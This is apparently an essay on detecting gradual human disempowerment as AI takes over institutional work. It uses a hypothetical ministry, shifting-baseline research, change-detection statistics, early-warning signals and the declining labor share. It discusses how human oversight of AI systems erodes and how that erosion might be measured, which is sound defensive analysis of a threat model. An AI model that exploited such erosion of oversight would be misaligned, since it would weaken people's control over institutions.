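People may also change what they count as an instance of something. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 21 Harvard students saw a thousand dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start.

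The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become rarer, instructed them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared in more complex judgments: people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and people acting as an ethics board began to reject ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

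Levari and colleagues concluded that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their success. In gradual disempowerment, people may instead fail to notice a loss. If thorough human review becomes rare, officials may start to count a glance at the system's summary as a review, and the number of "reviewed" files may hold steady while the reviews become much shallower. In another experiment, the researchers did the reverse and made blue dots more common, and students became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, as reliance on AI spreads, people might keep the word "overreliance" for ever more extreme cases.

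These are analogies from laboratory tasks, and the effect is not universal. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online experiment in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. With feedback after each picture on whether they had been right, the volunteers were less willing to identify disease when it was rare, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Without feedback, they leaned slightly in the direction Levari and colleagues had found, but the effect was not statistically reliable. Officials seldom learn whether they were right to approve a file unread, since a badly designed bridge may take decades to cause trouble. Their situation is therefore closer to the one without feedback, where this evidence leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

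### Turning a slow trend into a yes or no

If gradual change is easy to overlook, an advisor might present it differently. Liu, Snell and colleagues compared two ways of presenting it in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They recruited 799 people online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time.

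On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference also appeared with records from real lakes. In a second experiment, the researchers built both kinds of data to change steadily, but 73 percent of those who saw lake data thought they saw a break in the pattern, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures.

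A statistical model that estimates the most probable date of a break produced the same error. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that the model could treat a slow warming as ordinary variation. It could not treat a run of frozen years followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones that way, so it concentrated its probability on a few dates. An AI advisor that used this method without checking its assumptions could tell a minister that her ministry lost control in year six, when it had been losing control at the same rate all along.

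The yes-or-no graph catches people's attention partly because it makes them believe something false, which creates a dilemma for an honest advisor. The advisor could show whether the ministry passed its yearly test of running for a week with the system off, and add that the staff's skills had declined steadily before the first failure. It should use the detailed scores for its own analysis, because a ministry can pass the test every year until it is too late to recover. Liu and colleagues point out that their participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, while people usually live through a change one year at a time.

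Sharp events seem to register in daily life, but only weakly. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* surveyed 1,605 people and found that those who had experienced more record-breaking days rated daytime heat in 2022 as worse, compared with earlier years. It estimated that ten more record days worsened that rating by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and it found no detectable effect of the records on belief in climate change.

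### Whether an AI advisor's baseline moves too

Unless its developer updates it, an AI model should judge a given file in year ten much as it did in year one, because it has no career over which to grow used to unread files. It can also compare records from any year with the present, which seems to protect managers who have bird counts to consult. If the ministry kept good records in year one, an advisor could report in seconds that officials rejected far more of the system's recommendations then than they do now.

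A person consulting an AI advisor can give it a shifting baseline by asking only about recent years. In 2012 a British conservation body set restoration aims for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using data from the previous ten years. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions to Scotland*, this ignored two centuries of lost biodiversity. A minister who gives an advisor three years of figures and asks whether anything is wrong invites the same mistake, however capable the advisor is.

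The choice of years can even reverse a trend. *Perceptions of environmental changes among a climate-vulnerable population from Bangladesh* reports that average temperatures in one region rose by 0.006°C a year from 1951 to 2020 but fell by 0.036°C a year from 2001 to 2020. The later trend is downward because the decade after 2001 was extraordinarily hot. The paper also reports that 15 of those last 20 years were warmer than the 1951–1990 average, but a truthful advisor asked only about the trend since 2001 would report cooling.

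Comparisons with other institutions can mislead in the same way. If every ministry has adopted similar systems, an advisor can correctly say that a rejection rate of one in a hundred is normal.

What the advisor treats as normal may also change with each new version. The training data of a 2036 model will include much more text about offices where AI writes the files, and a smaller share of it will describe officials writing them. The data will still include two centuries of older writing, so the model could describe a ministry of 1990 well if asked. But when nobody mentions a date, it may treat AI-written files as normal.

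Experiments show that the frequency of a pattern in training text can change a model's preferences, at least in grammar. English speakers say "donate a book to the library" and avoid "donate the library a book," and linguists think they learn this from hearing the usual form repeatedly. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, further training on altered text. Tripling the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs raised a measure of the model's preference for it by 0.73, from a starting value of 0.94. Tripling the unusual form lowered the measure by only 0.29. These results don't establish that a far larger model's views on government ministries would shift in the same way.

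Updating a model can also make it forget. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) tracks how models gain and lose concepts as developers train them on new material. Its results link forgetting to the structure of the internal circuits that represent each concept, so developers might one day be able to predict which concepts a model is at risk of losing. If the idea of an official who works through the whole file became rarely used, a developer would want to know whether the model was losing it.

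Some of the newer text will come from AI systems. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that became more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists used language models. Those abstracts become training text for later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, rare cases disappeared first and the text eventually turned into nonsense. In year ten of the ministry's story, an official who writes a whole file unaided is one of those rare cases. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models avoid this collapse if the original human text stays in the training data.

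People could also pass their own adaptation on to AI systems. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters who have grown used to approving AI work may prefer answers that treat that as routine. This is plausible, but the evidence on how much raters' tastes shape models is mixed even for something as simple as vocabulary. Juzek and Ward studied words that models overuse, such as "delve", and found no sign that training data or model architecture caused the overuse. Their comparison of models was consistent with human ratings playing a part, but in their online experiment people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

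Models' answers can change between versions. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that it answered nearly all the questions of an opinion survey in March but fewer than a quarter in June. A change so large within three months probably came from the company's adjustments rather than from changes in the world. But it shows that a ministry could lose its point of comparison through an update it did not request.

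None of these experiments tested whether newer models judge the same delegation of authority more leniently than older ones, so the central worry about AI advisors' baselines rests on analogy. Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that researchers need to explain the change in a model's behavior as well as its behavior before and after. In one of its experiments, researchers counted how often a model's medical answers included cautions, such as advice to consult a professional, before and after they added examples to its prompt. A ministry could similarly count how often each version of its advisor recommends that a person read the file.

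### Fixed points of comparison

Meteorologists already use two baselines. For everyday purposes, the World Meteorological Organization compares the weather with a recent thirty-year average, updated every ten years, but it measures long-term change against the 1961–1990 average. Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived* (2019) compared one American winter's temperatures with the 1880–1929 average and with a weighted average of 2011–2017, which represented what people were used to. The same winter could be mild by the older baseline and cold by the newer one, and a reader who sees both can understand why it felt cold.

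The ministry could do the same by printing each year's rejection rate and error-finding score beside those from the previous year and from year one. This takes almost no work, as long as somebody saves the year-one figures and their definitions in a form that later staff can still read.

The ministry could also keep its old advisor as a safeguard. In year ten, it could give the same description of its work to the current model and the year-one model, and look for cases where only the older one recommends more human review. Researchers who test forecasting already use models trained only on older text. The ministry would need a copy it can run itself, or a contract that guarantees access. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving a model does not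 let customers use it. The old model would also lack information about later laws and engineering methods, and might flag practices that had since proved safe.

Repeating the same survey question every year is cheaper, but the words may come to mean something different to the people answering. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues found a way to measure such differences in a 2004 study of China and Mexico. They asked people how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party and China had no competitive national elections. They also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of invented people with more or less political influence. When they used these ratings to adjust for each country's standards, the order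 reversed.

The ministry could repeat this method every year. Officials would rate how much control an invented colleague has when approving a hundred files a week from the system's summaries. If their average rating rises from 3 to 6 out of 10 while the description stays the same, their standards have changed. Giving the same descriptions to each new version of the AI advisor would provide the missing test of whether its judgments are changing too, as long as the ministry keeps the descriptions out of the models' training data.

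### Why an old baseline cannot settle the matter

A reference year shows how much has changed since then, but not whether the change is a loss. In 1920 human operators connected most telephone calls, and now they connect almost none. Few people would call that disempowerment, because callers still choose whom to ring. An older baseline can also be worse than the present. In 1900 no British woman could vote for a member of parliament, so a 1900 baseline for people's influence over the state would measure the influence of some men.

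It may also be unclear which year to choose as the baseline. Lynx disappeared from Scotland in the Middle Ages and wolves several centuries later, so people who want to restore the country's wildlife have to decide which period to restore. Standards can also change for reasons other than forgetting. Levari and colleagues note that people now use the word "aggression" much more broadly than in 1960, and take no position on whether that is good or bad. Officials who come to accept a practice that once alarmed them may have learned that it is safe.

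The ministry can avoid some of this argument by basing its minimum on what it needs to be able to do, such as the 300 files a year that keep five people competent to check bridge programs. That minimum is the same whether officials read a thousand files in year one or six hundred. The year-one record is then needed only to show how quickly the ministry is approaching the minimum.

Where no such requirement exists, people who have tried both arrangements are the best judges. The ministry could work in the old way for a month and let officials compare. By year ten, many of them would be out of practice, so they would find that month slow and exhausting and might prefer the system for that reason alone. The trial would be much more informative in year three.

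## How long a slow drift takes to detect

Suppose the ministry saves its year-one records, never changes its definitions, and tests its officials with planted errors every month. The scores will still rise and fall, because some tests are harder than others and some months are busier. An advisor that sees a two-point drop has to decide whether officials are losing their skill or have had a bad month. It can wait for more scores, but that delays any warning. Statisticians have worked out how long this wait must be on average, and their results apply to any observer with the same data, however intelligent.

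### Adding up small departures

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, for detecting when a factory process has gone wrong.

Suppose officials normally find 60 errors out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the average) of 4 points. The advisor wants to notice a lasting fall to 58, which is half a standard deviation. For each new score, it works out how much more probable that score would be after such a fall than before it, and takes the logarithm. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is *z*/2 − 1/8, where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the score lies below 60. A score of 56 therefore adds 3/8 to the evidence for a fall, while a score of 60 takes away 1/8 and a score of 62 takes away 3/8. The advisor keeps a running total,

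*W*<sub>*n*</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *z*<sub>*n*</sub>/2 − 1/8),

and raises an alarm when *W* reaches a chosen threshold. The total never drops below zero, so years of good scores cannot build up a credit that hides a later fall. While officials keep their skill, the average month pulls the total down by 1/8. After the fall, *z* averages 1/2, and the average month pushes the total up by 1/8.

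The older Shewhart chart, still common in factories, compares only the latest observation with a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this ignores the information in earlier observations, which matters most when the change is small. If both methods average one false alarm in 50 years, the Shewhart chart takes about 134 months to detect the ministry's two-point fall, and CUSUM takes about 27. A minister who looks only at the latest year's drop is using something like a Shewhart chart.

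### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, treated this as an optimization problem. He fixed how often false alarms may occur and looked for the method with the shortest average delay in the worst case, where the change comes at the least convenient moment. He showed that no method can do much better than Page's when false alarms are rare, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that Page's method is exactly the best by this standard. The shortest delay is roughly

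delay ≈ ln(*A*) / *I*,

where *A* is the average number of observations between false alarms and *I* is the information per observation, meaning the evidence that an average observation adds after the change. For a shift of *d* standard deviations in a bell curve, *I* = *d*²/2.

In the ministry, *d* is 0.5, so *I* is 0.125. With one false alarm in 50 years, *A* is 600 months, and its natural logarithm is about 6.4. The rule therefore gives a delay of about 51 months.

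This is too pessimistic, because the rule is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more precise version that subtracts a constant from the logarithm. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund includes such a correction and gives the 27 months mentioned above.

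| Average time between false alarms | Delay by the simple rule | Delay by Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33 months | 12 months |
| 50 years | 51 months | 27 months |
| 500 years | 70 months | 45 months |

The simple rule is still useful for comparisons. In this example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds at most about 18 months of delay. The size of the shift affects the delay more. If the officials' scores fell by only one point, a quarter of a standard deviation, the delay would be about 70 months by Siegmund's approximation.

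Detection delay depends on the number of observations, so a ministry that measures more often can detect a change sooner. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the shift, which would be two months with daily data or one second with 60 observations a second. That was lucky, since the same threshold would need about 250 observations on average. With a threshold half as high, CUSUM would have given a false alarm long before the shift.

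Lorden's result assumes that the advisor knows what normal scores look like and how large a shift to expect. If it has to estimate these, it will usually take longer to detect the shift. An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts that Lorden later served on a committee that studied a surge in home runs in American professional baseball. The surge was obvious from the statistics, but to explain it the committee analyzed vast amounts of game data, commissioned laboratory tests on baseballs and sent Lorden to the factory in Costa Rica. The ministry would have to do similar work to find out whether its scores fell because officials had lost skill or because the examiner had begun planting subtler errors.

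### Steady trends

Page's method suits a sudden, lasting shift, but a ministry that hands over a little more each year will probably see a gradual decline. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how many years of monthly data scientists need to detect a steady trend in quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. Their formula is

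*n*\* = [3.3 × (*σ*/*ω*) × √((1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*))]<sup>2/3</sup>.

Here *ω* is the size of the trend per year, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise (the monthly variation that the trend does not explain), and *φ* is the autocorrelation, or how closely one month's noise resembles the next month's. High autocorrelation produces long runs of good or bad months that look like trends. The number 3.3 comes from requiring the estimated trend to be at least two standard errors from zero, and adding enough margin that a real trend passes this test 90 percent of the time.

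With noise of 3 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a decline of one point a year takes just over six and a half years to detect. A decline of a quarter of a point a year takes almost 17 years (Weatherhead and colleagues list 16.6).

The advisor takes seventeen years to detect the slower decline, but officials have lost only about four points by then, compared with nearly seven in the faster case. The formula implies that the loss at detection grows only with the cube root of the drift's speed, so a drift eight times slower takes four times as long to detect but causes half the loss by then.

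Slowness alone therefore does not prevent an advisor from warning in time. The ministry's score for causal influence falls by about 4.4 points a year. With the same noise and autocorrelation, an advisor would detect the decline after about two and a half years, when the score had fallen 11 points. That is well before a warning would become too late, early in year six.

### What makes detection late

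The same decline would take longer to detect with a poor indicator. If the noise were 10 points and the autocorrelation 0.8, detection would take almost eight years, and the warning would come more than two years too late. Testing less often also delays detection. If the ministry tested officials only once a year, with 3 points of noise, it would need about ten and a half years to detect a decline of one point a year, instead of six and a half.

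A steady indicator can be a poor one if it hardly responds to the change. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that measured ultraviolet radiation. Detecting a trend of 5 percent a decade would take 16 years in Tucson and 20 in Detroit, because Tucson's readings vary less. But past ozone losses suggested a larger trend in Detroit, and detecting the trends that scientists expected would take 26 years there and 30 in Tucson. The extreme case in the ministry is the share of files that officials sign, which has no noise because it is always 100 percent.

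Interruptions in the record also delay detection. If scientists replace an instrument or move a station, the readings may jump by an unknown amount, and they must estimate the jump as well as the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump halfway through the record makes detection take roughly 50 percent longer. Ignoring the jump is worse, because it can create a false trend or hide a real one. The ministry would face the same problem whenever it redesigned its test or its supplier updated the AI system. It could avoid much of the delay by running the old and new versions side by side for a while to measure the jump.

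An advisor may not know how long it will need to detect a drift. In Weatherhead and colleagues' example of a Japanese ozone record, the formula predicts that detecting a trend would take 13.6 years. If scientists had only two years of data from which to estimate the autocorrelation, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20 years. With five years of data, the range would narrow to about 11 to 17.

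An accelerating loss is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves less time to respond after it is detected. Liang and colleagues study changes that keep growing after they begin, such as a new wave of a pandemic, in which infections at first rise roughly exponentially. Evidence of these changes accumulates faster and faster, so detection is relatively quick, but the damage also grows faster afterward. Suppose an advisor detects a loss when it reaches 6 points, and a loss of 40 points is beyond recovery. If officials lose one point a year, the ministry has another 34 years to respond. If the loss doubles every year, it has about two years and nine months, so a response that takes three years would be too late.

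Liang and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the difference between the new state and the old one fades. If it fades too quickly, evidence grows so slowly that even the best methods perform very badly. A ministry could accidentally produce such a signal if its officials learned which kinds of errors the examiner tends to plant. Their scores would drift back to 60 while their ability to judge a real bridge program stayed low.

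### Warning signs before a tipping point

Some systems change little for a long time and then shift suddenly, as when a clear lake turns murky within a season. A trend in the average may give little warning of such a shift. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that predicting these tipping points is extremely difficult, but that many kinds of systems may show similar warning signs as they approach one.

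The best-known sign is critical slowing down. A stable system recovers quickly from a small disturbance, but as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point, the forces that return it to normal weaken and recovery takes longer. Each month then resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises. New disturbances also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so variance rises too. In the simplest model, each month's departure from normal is *φ* times the previous month's plus a new random shock, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*²). If *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger.

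The ministry might notice that it is losing capacity by tracking how long it takes to clear a backlog. Suppose a flu outbreak in year two leaves unread files that officials clear within a week, while those left by a similar outbreak in year six take two months. The average backlog for the year might hardly have changed, but the ministry is less able to recover.

The warning signs have worked in at least one large experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete. However, the food web was already reorganizing when they appeared, and the researchers knew they were pushing the lake toward a shift.

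Outside an experiment, the signs are much less reliable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, explain that the usual methods assume the system has the right kind of tipping point and that some outside pressure is pushing it there gradually. A sudden large shock, a chance fluctuation, or a pressure that rises too fast for a trend to show can tip the system without warning. Variance can also rise when no transition is coming, and in some systems it does not rise before one. Even when these assumptions held, Boettiger and Hastings found that error rates for common signs could be "quite severe". They got better results by fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point and comparing it with a model of a stable one.

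Studying only disasters can also lead researchers to overestimate such signs. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings describe a Californian trial in which the prosecution put the chance of a random match with a witness's description at less than one in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision. In a region of millions of people, several innocent people might match the description, so the small chance of a random match did not mean that innocence was equally unlikely.

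Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that were stable except for random births and deaths. By chance, 266 of them died out. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation before extinction, although no underlying change had pushed them toward collapse. A run of bad luck long enough to wipe out a population also looks like a warning sign. The model-based method gave no false signal in any of the 266 cases. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large fluctuation can mislead in the same way, even if the system recovers.

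An AI advisor that has read a lot of history could learn many unreliable warning signs by looking only at republics that failed. For example, it might find that republics that became dictatorships first had years of volatile elections, and conclude that volatile elections signal the end of a republic. To know how reliable that sign is, it would also have to count the republics that had volatile elections and survived.

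### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have argued publicly about this problem. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so for earlier decades they rely on indicators such as the sea temperature south of Greenland.

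In 2021 the climate researcher Niklas Boers reported signs of declining stability in several of these indicators. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used a long temperature record to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded in 2021, with medium confidence, that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100.

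In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues replied that historical data could not support a date for the collapse. When they varied the assumptions, the indicator and the treatment of gaps in the old measurements, they obtained dates from 2050 to 8065. Boers had helped raise the alarm about declining stability, and he did not withdraw that warning in the later work. The indicators may justify a general warning that the circulation is losing stability, but researchers disagree about whether they also justify giving a date.

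An advisor watching for a loss of human influence would be in a weaker position than these climate scientists, who agree on much of the physics and have more than a century of temperature records. Nobody has shown that ministries or economies have the kind of tipping point that produces critical slowing down. If officials' influence simply declines a little each year until the last trainer retires, the rise in variance that would serve as a warning may never appear.

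Unlike oceanographers, the ministry can disturb its own system on purpose and measure directly how quickly it recovers. It could record how long officials take to catch up after the yearly week with the AI system switched off. Better still, if it has several regional offices, it could leave one working in the old way, like the second lake.

### What a more capable advisor could add

Lorden's limit applies to an observer who has a particular set of data and no idea when a change is likely. A superhuman advisor could do better by getting more data or by knowing more about what to expect.

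If the advisor knew how hard each month's test was and how busy the officials had been, it might be able to adjust the scores to remove some of the noise. Halving the noise would cut the time to detect a decline of one point a year from just over six and a half years to a little over four. Knowing exactly where the scores stood when the decline began would save the same amount of time, because the advisor would no longer have to estimate the starting level along with the trend. Doing both would cut the time to about two years and eight months.

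An advisor could also combine many indicators. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring several series of data at once. Suppose the advisor has four monthly indicators with independent noise, and each shifts by half a standard deviation when officials lose skill. Their information adds up, and the average delay falls from 27 months with one indicator to between nine and ten with all four.

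Real indicators are seldom independent. In a busy month, officials probably find fewer errors, reject fewer recommendations and spend less time on each file. If the noise in each pair of indicators had a correlation of 0.5, using four of them would reduce the delay to only about 19 months. Even an unlimited number could not reduce it below about 16 months, because the shared noise never averages out. An advisor with access to every file might get close to this limit quite soon.

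Prior knowledge can help as much as extra data. Suppose an advisor wants to be 99 percent sure that officials' scores have fallen since a known date. If it starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of this, it needs evidence that multiplies the odds by almost 10,000. At the rate of evidence in the earlier example, that takes about 74 months. If reports from other ministries have already raised its estimate to 50 percent, the evidence needs to multiply the odds by only 99, which takes about 37 months. A good causal theory can also supply a higher starting probability, but a bad one will make the advisor see declines that are not there.

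Even a superhuman advisor has to wait for the next monthly score, and it cannot recover results from a test that nobody gave. It can recommend more frequent tests, tests in more offices, or a deliberate trial, and this may be its most useful advice in the early years.

### The cost of false alarms

An advisor that watches more indicators will also raise more false alarms. If it watches 100 separate indicators, each with one false alarm in 50 years, it will raise about two a year. To keep the total to one in 50 years, it would have to allow each indicator only one in 5,000 years. The delay in detecting a half-standard-deviation shift in any one of them would then rise from 27 months to about 63. An advisor with a causal theory can avoid much of this added delay by watching only the few indicators it expects to move.

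The problem is worse when real losses of skill are rare. Suppose a government monitors 100 ministries, each of which begins to lose skill about once a century and produces a false alarm about once in 50 years. About two out of three alarms will then be false, even though the monitoring works as designed.

The harm false alarms do depends on how people react to them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied the Carolina coast after the hurricanes of 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary evacuation orders had little effect on whether people evacuated. People may forgive a false alarm if they understand why the forecasters gave it. In both cases, though, everyone knew within days whether the storm had come, whereas a minister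 who retrains five engineers because of a warning about slow drift may never learn whether she needed to.

A simple calculation suggests that an advisor should warn early. If retraining costs $1 million and losing the ability to check bridges costs $20 million, retraining is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 5 percent. But if the advisor warns whenever the chance reaches 5 percent, about 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false, and the calculation doesn't include the trust lost with each false warning.

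Most research on change detection fixes the acceptable rate of false alarms and then looks for the shortest detection delay. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) also considers the reverse, fixing the required delay and minimizing false alarms. The reverse approach suits a ministry with a deadline. If it must detect a half-standard-deviation shift within a year, it has to accept a false alarm about every five years, as in the table above.

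That would be too many false alarms if each one led to a hiring program, but the advisor could respond to a first alarm by asking for a special week of testing, with as many planted errors as officials would normally face in two years. If most of the monthly noise comes from which errors each test happens to contain, that week would provide about as much evidence as two years of normal testing. It would help less if the noise came from a busy season, which would affect the whole week. The advisor would recommend hiring to the minister only if officials did badly in that test as well, so a false alarm would usually take up one week of officials' time.

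## Two slow losses of influence that were measured as they happened

The detection times for the ministry came from formulas and invented scores, but experts have also watched two real groups lose influence over decades. American workers have received a shrinking share of the country's income, and voters in many countries have lost control over governments they elected. The time it took most specialists to accept each loss after it began shows how long recognition takes in practice.

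### The labor share

The labor share of national income includes wages, benefits and some of what the self-employed earn. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and in 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor counted it among the basic facts of economic growth. Other economists disputed this at first, but stability became a standard assumption.

In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline measure of the labor share stayed close to 64 percent from the late 1940s to the mid-1980s. It then drifted down, apart from a brief surge around the technology boom of the late 1990s, and averaged 58.3 percent from 2010 to 2012.

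The American decline therefore began in the late 1980s, but economists did not widely accept it until about 2013, a lag of about 25 years. When Elsby and his co-authors presented their paper that September, Slate's *Ooops! Foreign Trade Has Immiserated U.S. Workers After All* (2013) described it as "a bit of a blockbuster." The next year, *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) showed that the share had fallen in most countries and industries since the early 1980s. By 2020, *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) opened by citing both papers for a decline that "we have witnessed."

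Some specialists were faster, such as Olivier Blanchard, who wrote in 1997 about falling labor shares in continental Europe between 1980 and 1995. But an economist who knew the American figures well had good reasons to wait. In Conversable Economist's *Declining Labor Share* (2024), the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* describes watching the U.S. labor share fall in the early 1980s and deciding to wait a few years, after which it partly recovered. It fell again in the early 1990s and recovered strongly. When it fell in the early 2000s, he decided to wait once more, but that time it did not recover.

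His caution was reasonable, since a long record of falls and rebounds is evidence that the next fall will also reverse. But an analyst with the industry accounts could have seen that the last rebound was narrow and depended on a stock market boom, which made it less reassuring. Elsby and colleagues found that a few industries in technology and investment banking, where many employees received stock options, accounted for about half of the rise and fall in employees' share of output between 1998 and 2003.

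The earlier stability of employees' share of income was also partly a coincidence. Between 1948 and 1987, the economy moved from manufacturing toward services, which paid employees a smaller share of their income. That shift alone would have lowered employees' overall share by 2.7 percentage points, but rising shares within industries more than offset this. The largest rise was in education and health, where employees' share went from 50 to 84 percent.

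An analyst who noticed this in 1988 could have warned that employees' share in education and health, already 84 percent, had little room to grow. She would have been right to doubt that the overall share would stay constant, but might well have predicted the wrong cause of its decline. After 1987 the decline came from falling shares within industries, especially manufacturing and trade, while the shift between industries had almost no net effect. In the manufacture of non-durable goods such as food and chemicals, employees' share fell from 62 percent to 40 percent by 2011.

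### What counts as labor income

Part of the decline came from the way statisticians calculated it. When a woman owns a restaurant and works there, her income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her ovens and tables, but nobody records the split. So the Bureau assumed that self-employed people earned the same per hour as employees. This put their labor income in 1987 at 121 percent of their total income, which implied that their business property was losing them money. By 2012 the figure was 55 percent. Elsby and colleagues compared the result with the results of two other methods.

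| Measure of the labor share | Average 1948–1987 | Average 2010–2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 64.6% | 58.3% | −6.4 |
| Same return on capital for the self-employed as for other businesses | 62.9% | 59.3% | −3.6 |
| Same labor share for the self-employed as for the whole economy | 62.7% | 58.1% | −4.7 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column. About a third of the headline decline appears to be an artifact. Irving Kravis had set out these alternatives in 1959, so a better analyst could have corrected the series at any time without new data. But the correction might not have led to an earlier warning, because a smaller trend usually takes longer to detect.

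Whether labor's share has fallen can depend on whether depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, is subtracted from output. Suppose a company produces 100, pays its workers 60 and needs 10 to replace worn-out machines. Workers receive 60 percent of gross output, but two-thirds of the 90 that remains after replacement. Later the company uses more computers, which soon become obsolete, so replacement costs 16 and workers receive 56. Labor's gross share has fallen to 56 percent, but its net share is still two-thirds.

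CEPR (2024), a think tank in Washington, used the net measure for American corporations to argue that labor's share had not trended downward. The share was 67.7 percent in 1947 and 67.8 percent in 2023. Comparing only those two years leaves out the rises and falls between them, but it shows that two careful analysts can disagree about whether anything has been lost.

Economists also dispute how to treat intellectual property. Suppose an industry has an output of 100 and pays its workers 62, including 4 to researchers. If statisticians count the research as an investment the industry produced for itself, output becomes 104 and the labor share falls from 62 to 59.6 percent, though nobody's pay has changed. American statisticians made this change for research in 2013, and had already made it for software. Elsby and colleagues judged that the 2013 revision had little effect on the labor share's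 trend. In 2020 Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued that counting intellectual property as investment accounts for the entire decline in the American labor share.

Better data alone would not settle either dispute, because the two shares measure different things. The net share shows how workers and owners divide what they can spend. The gross share is more relevant to the concern about institutions that stop needing people, since it also falls when a business devotes more of its output to replacing old machines. An advisor would have to know which share its principal cares about before it could say when the loss began.

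Even the gross share can hide a loss among most workers, because it counts executives' salaries as labor income. According to Elsby and colleagues, the lower-paid 90 percent of employees received 75 percent of total pay in 1948 but only 54 percent in 2010. Given employees' share of output, this group's pay fell 14 points, from roughly 43 percent of business output to 29 percent, while the share for all employees fell by only three or four points.

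### Wait a few years again?

Economists no longer doubt that the labor share, on any gross measure, has declined. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reports that in 2022 the American share was at its lowest since the Great Depression. The share had also fallen in all of the 16 largest economies except Brazil, Britain and Russia. He sees no strong consensus about the deeper causes. Elsby and colleagues pointed to the offshoring of labor-intensive production, while Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper equipment. Barkai found that pure profits had grown at the expense of both labor and capital.

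An advisor could therefore have recognized the loss long before it could forecast where the loss would end. A trend caused by moving factories abroad stops when few factories are left to move, while one caused by cheaper machines could continue much longer.

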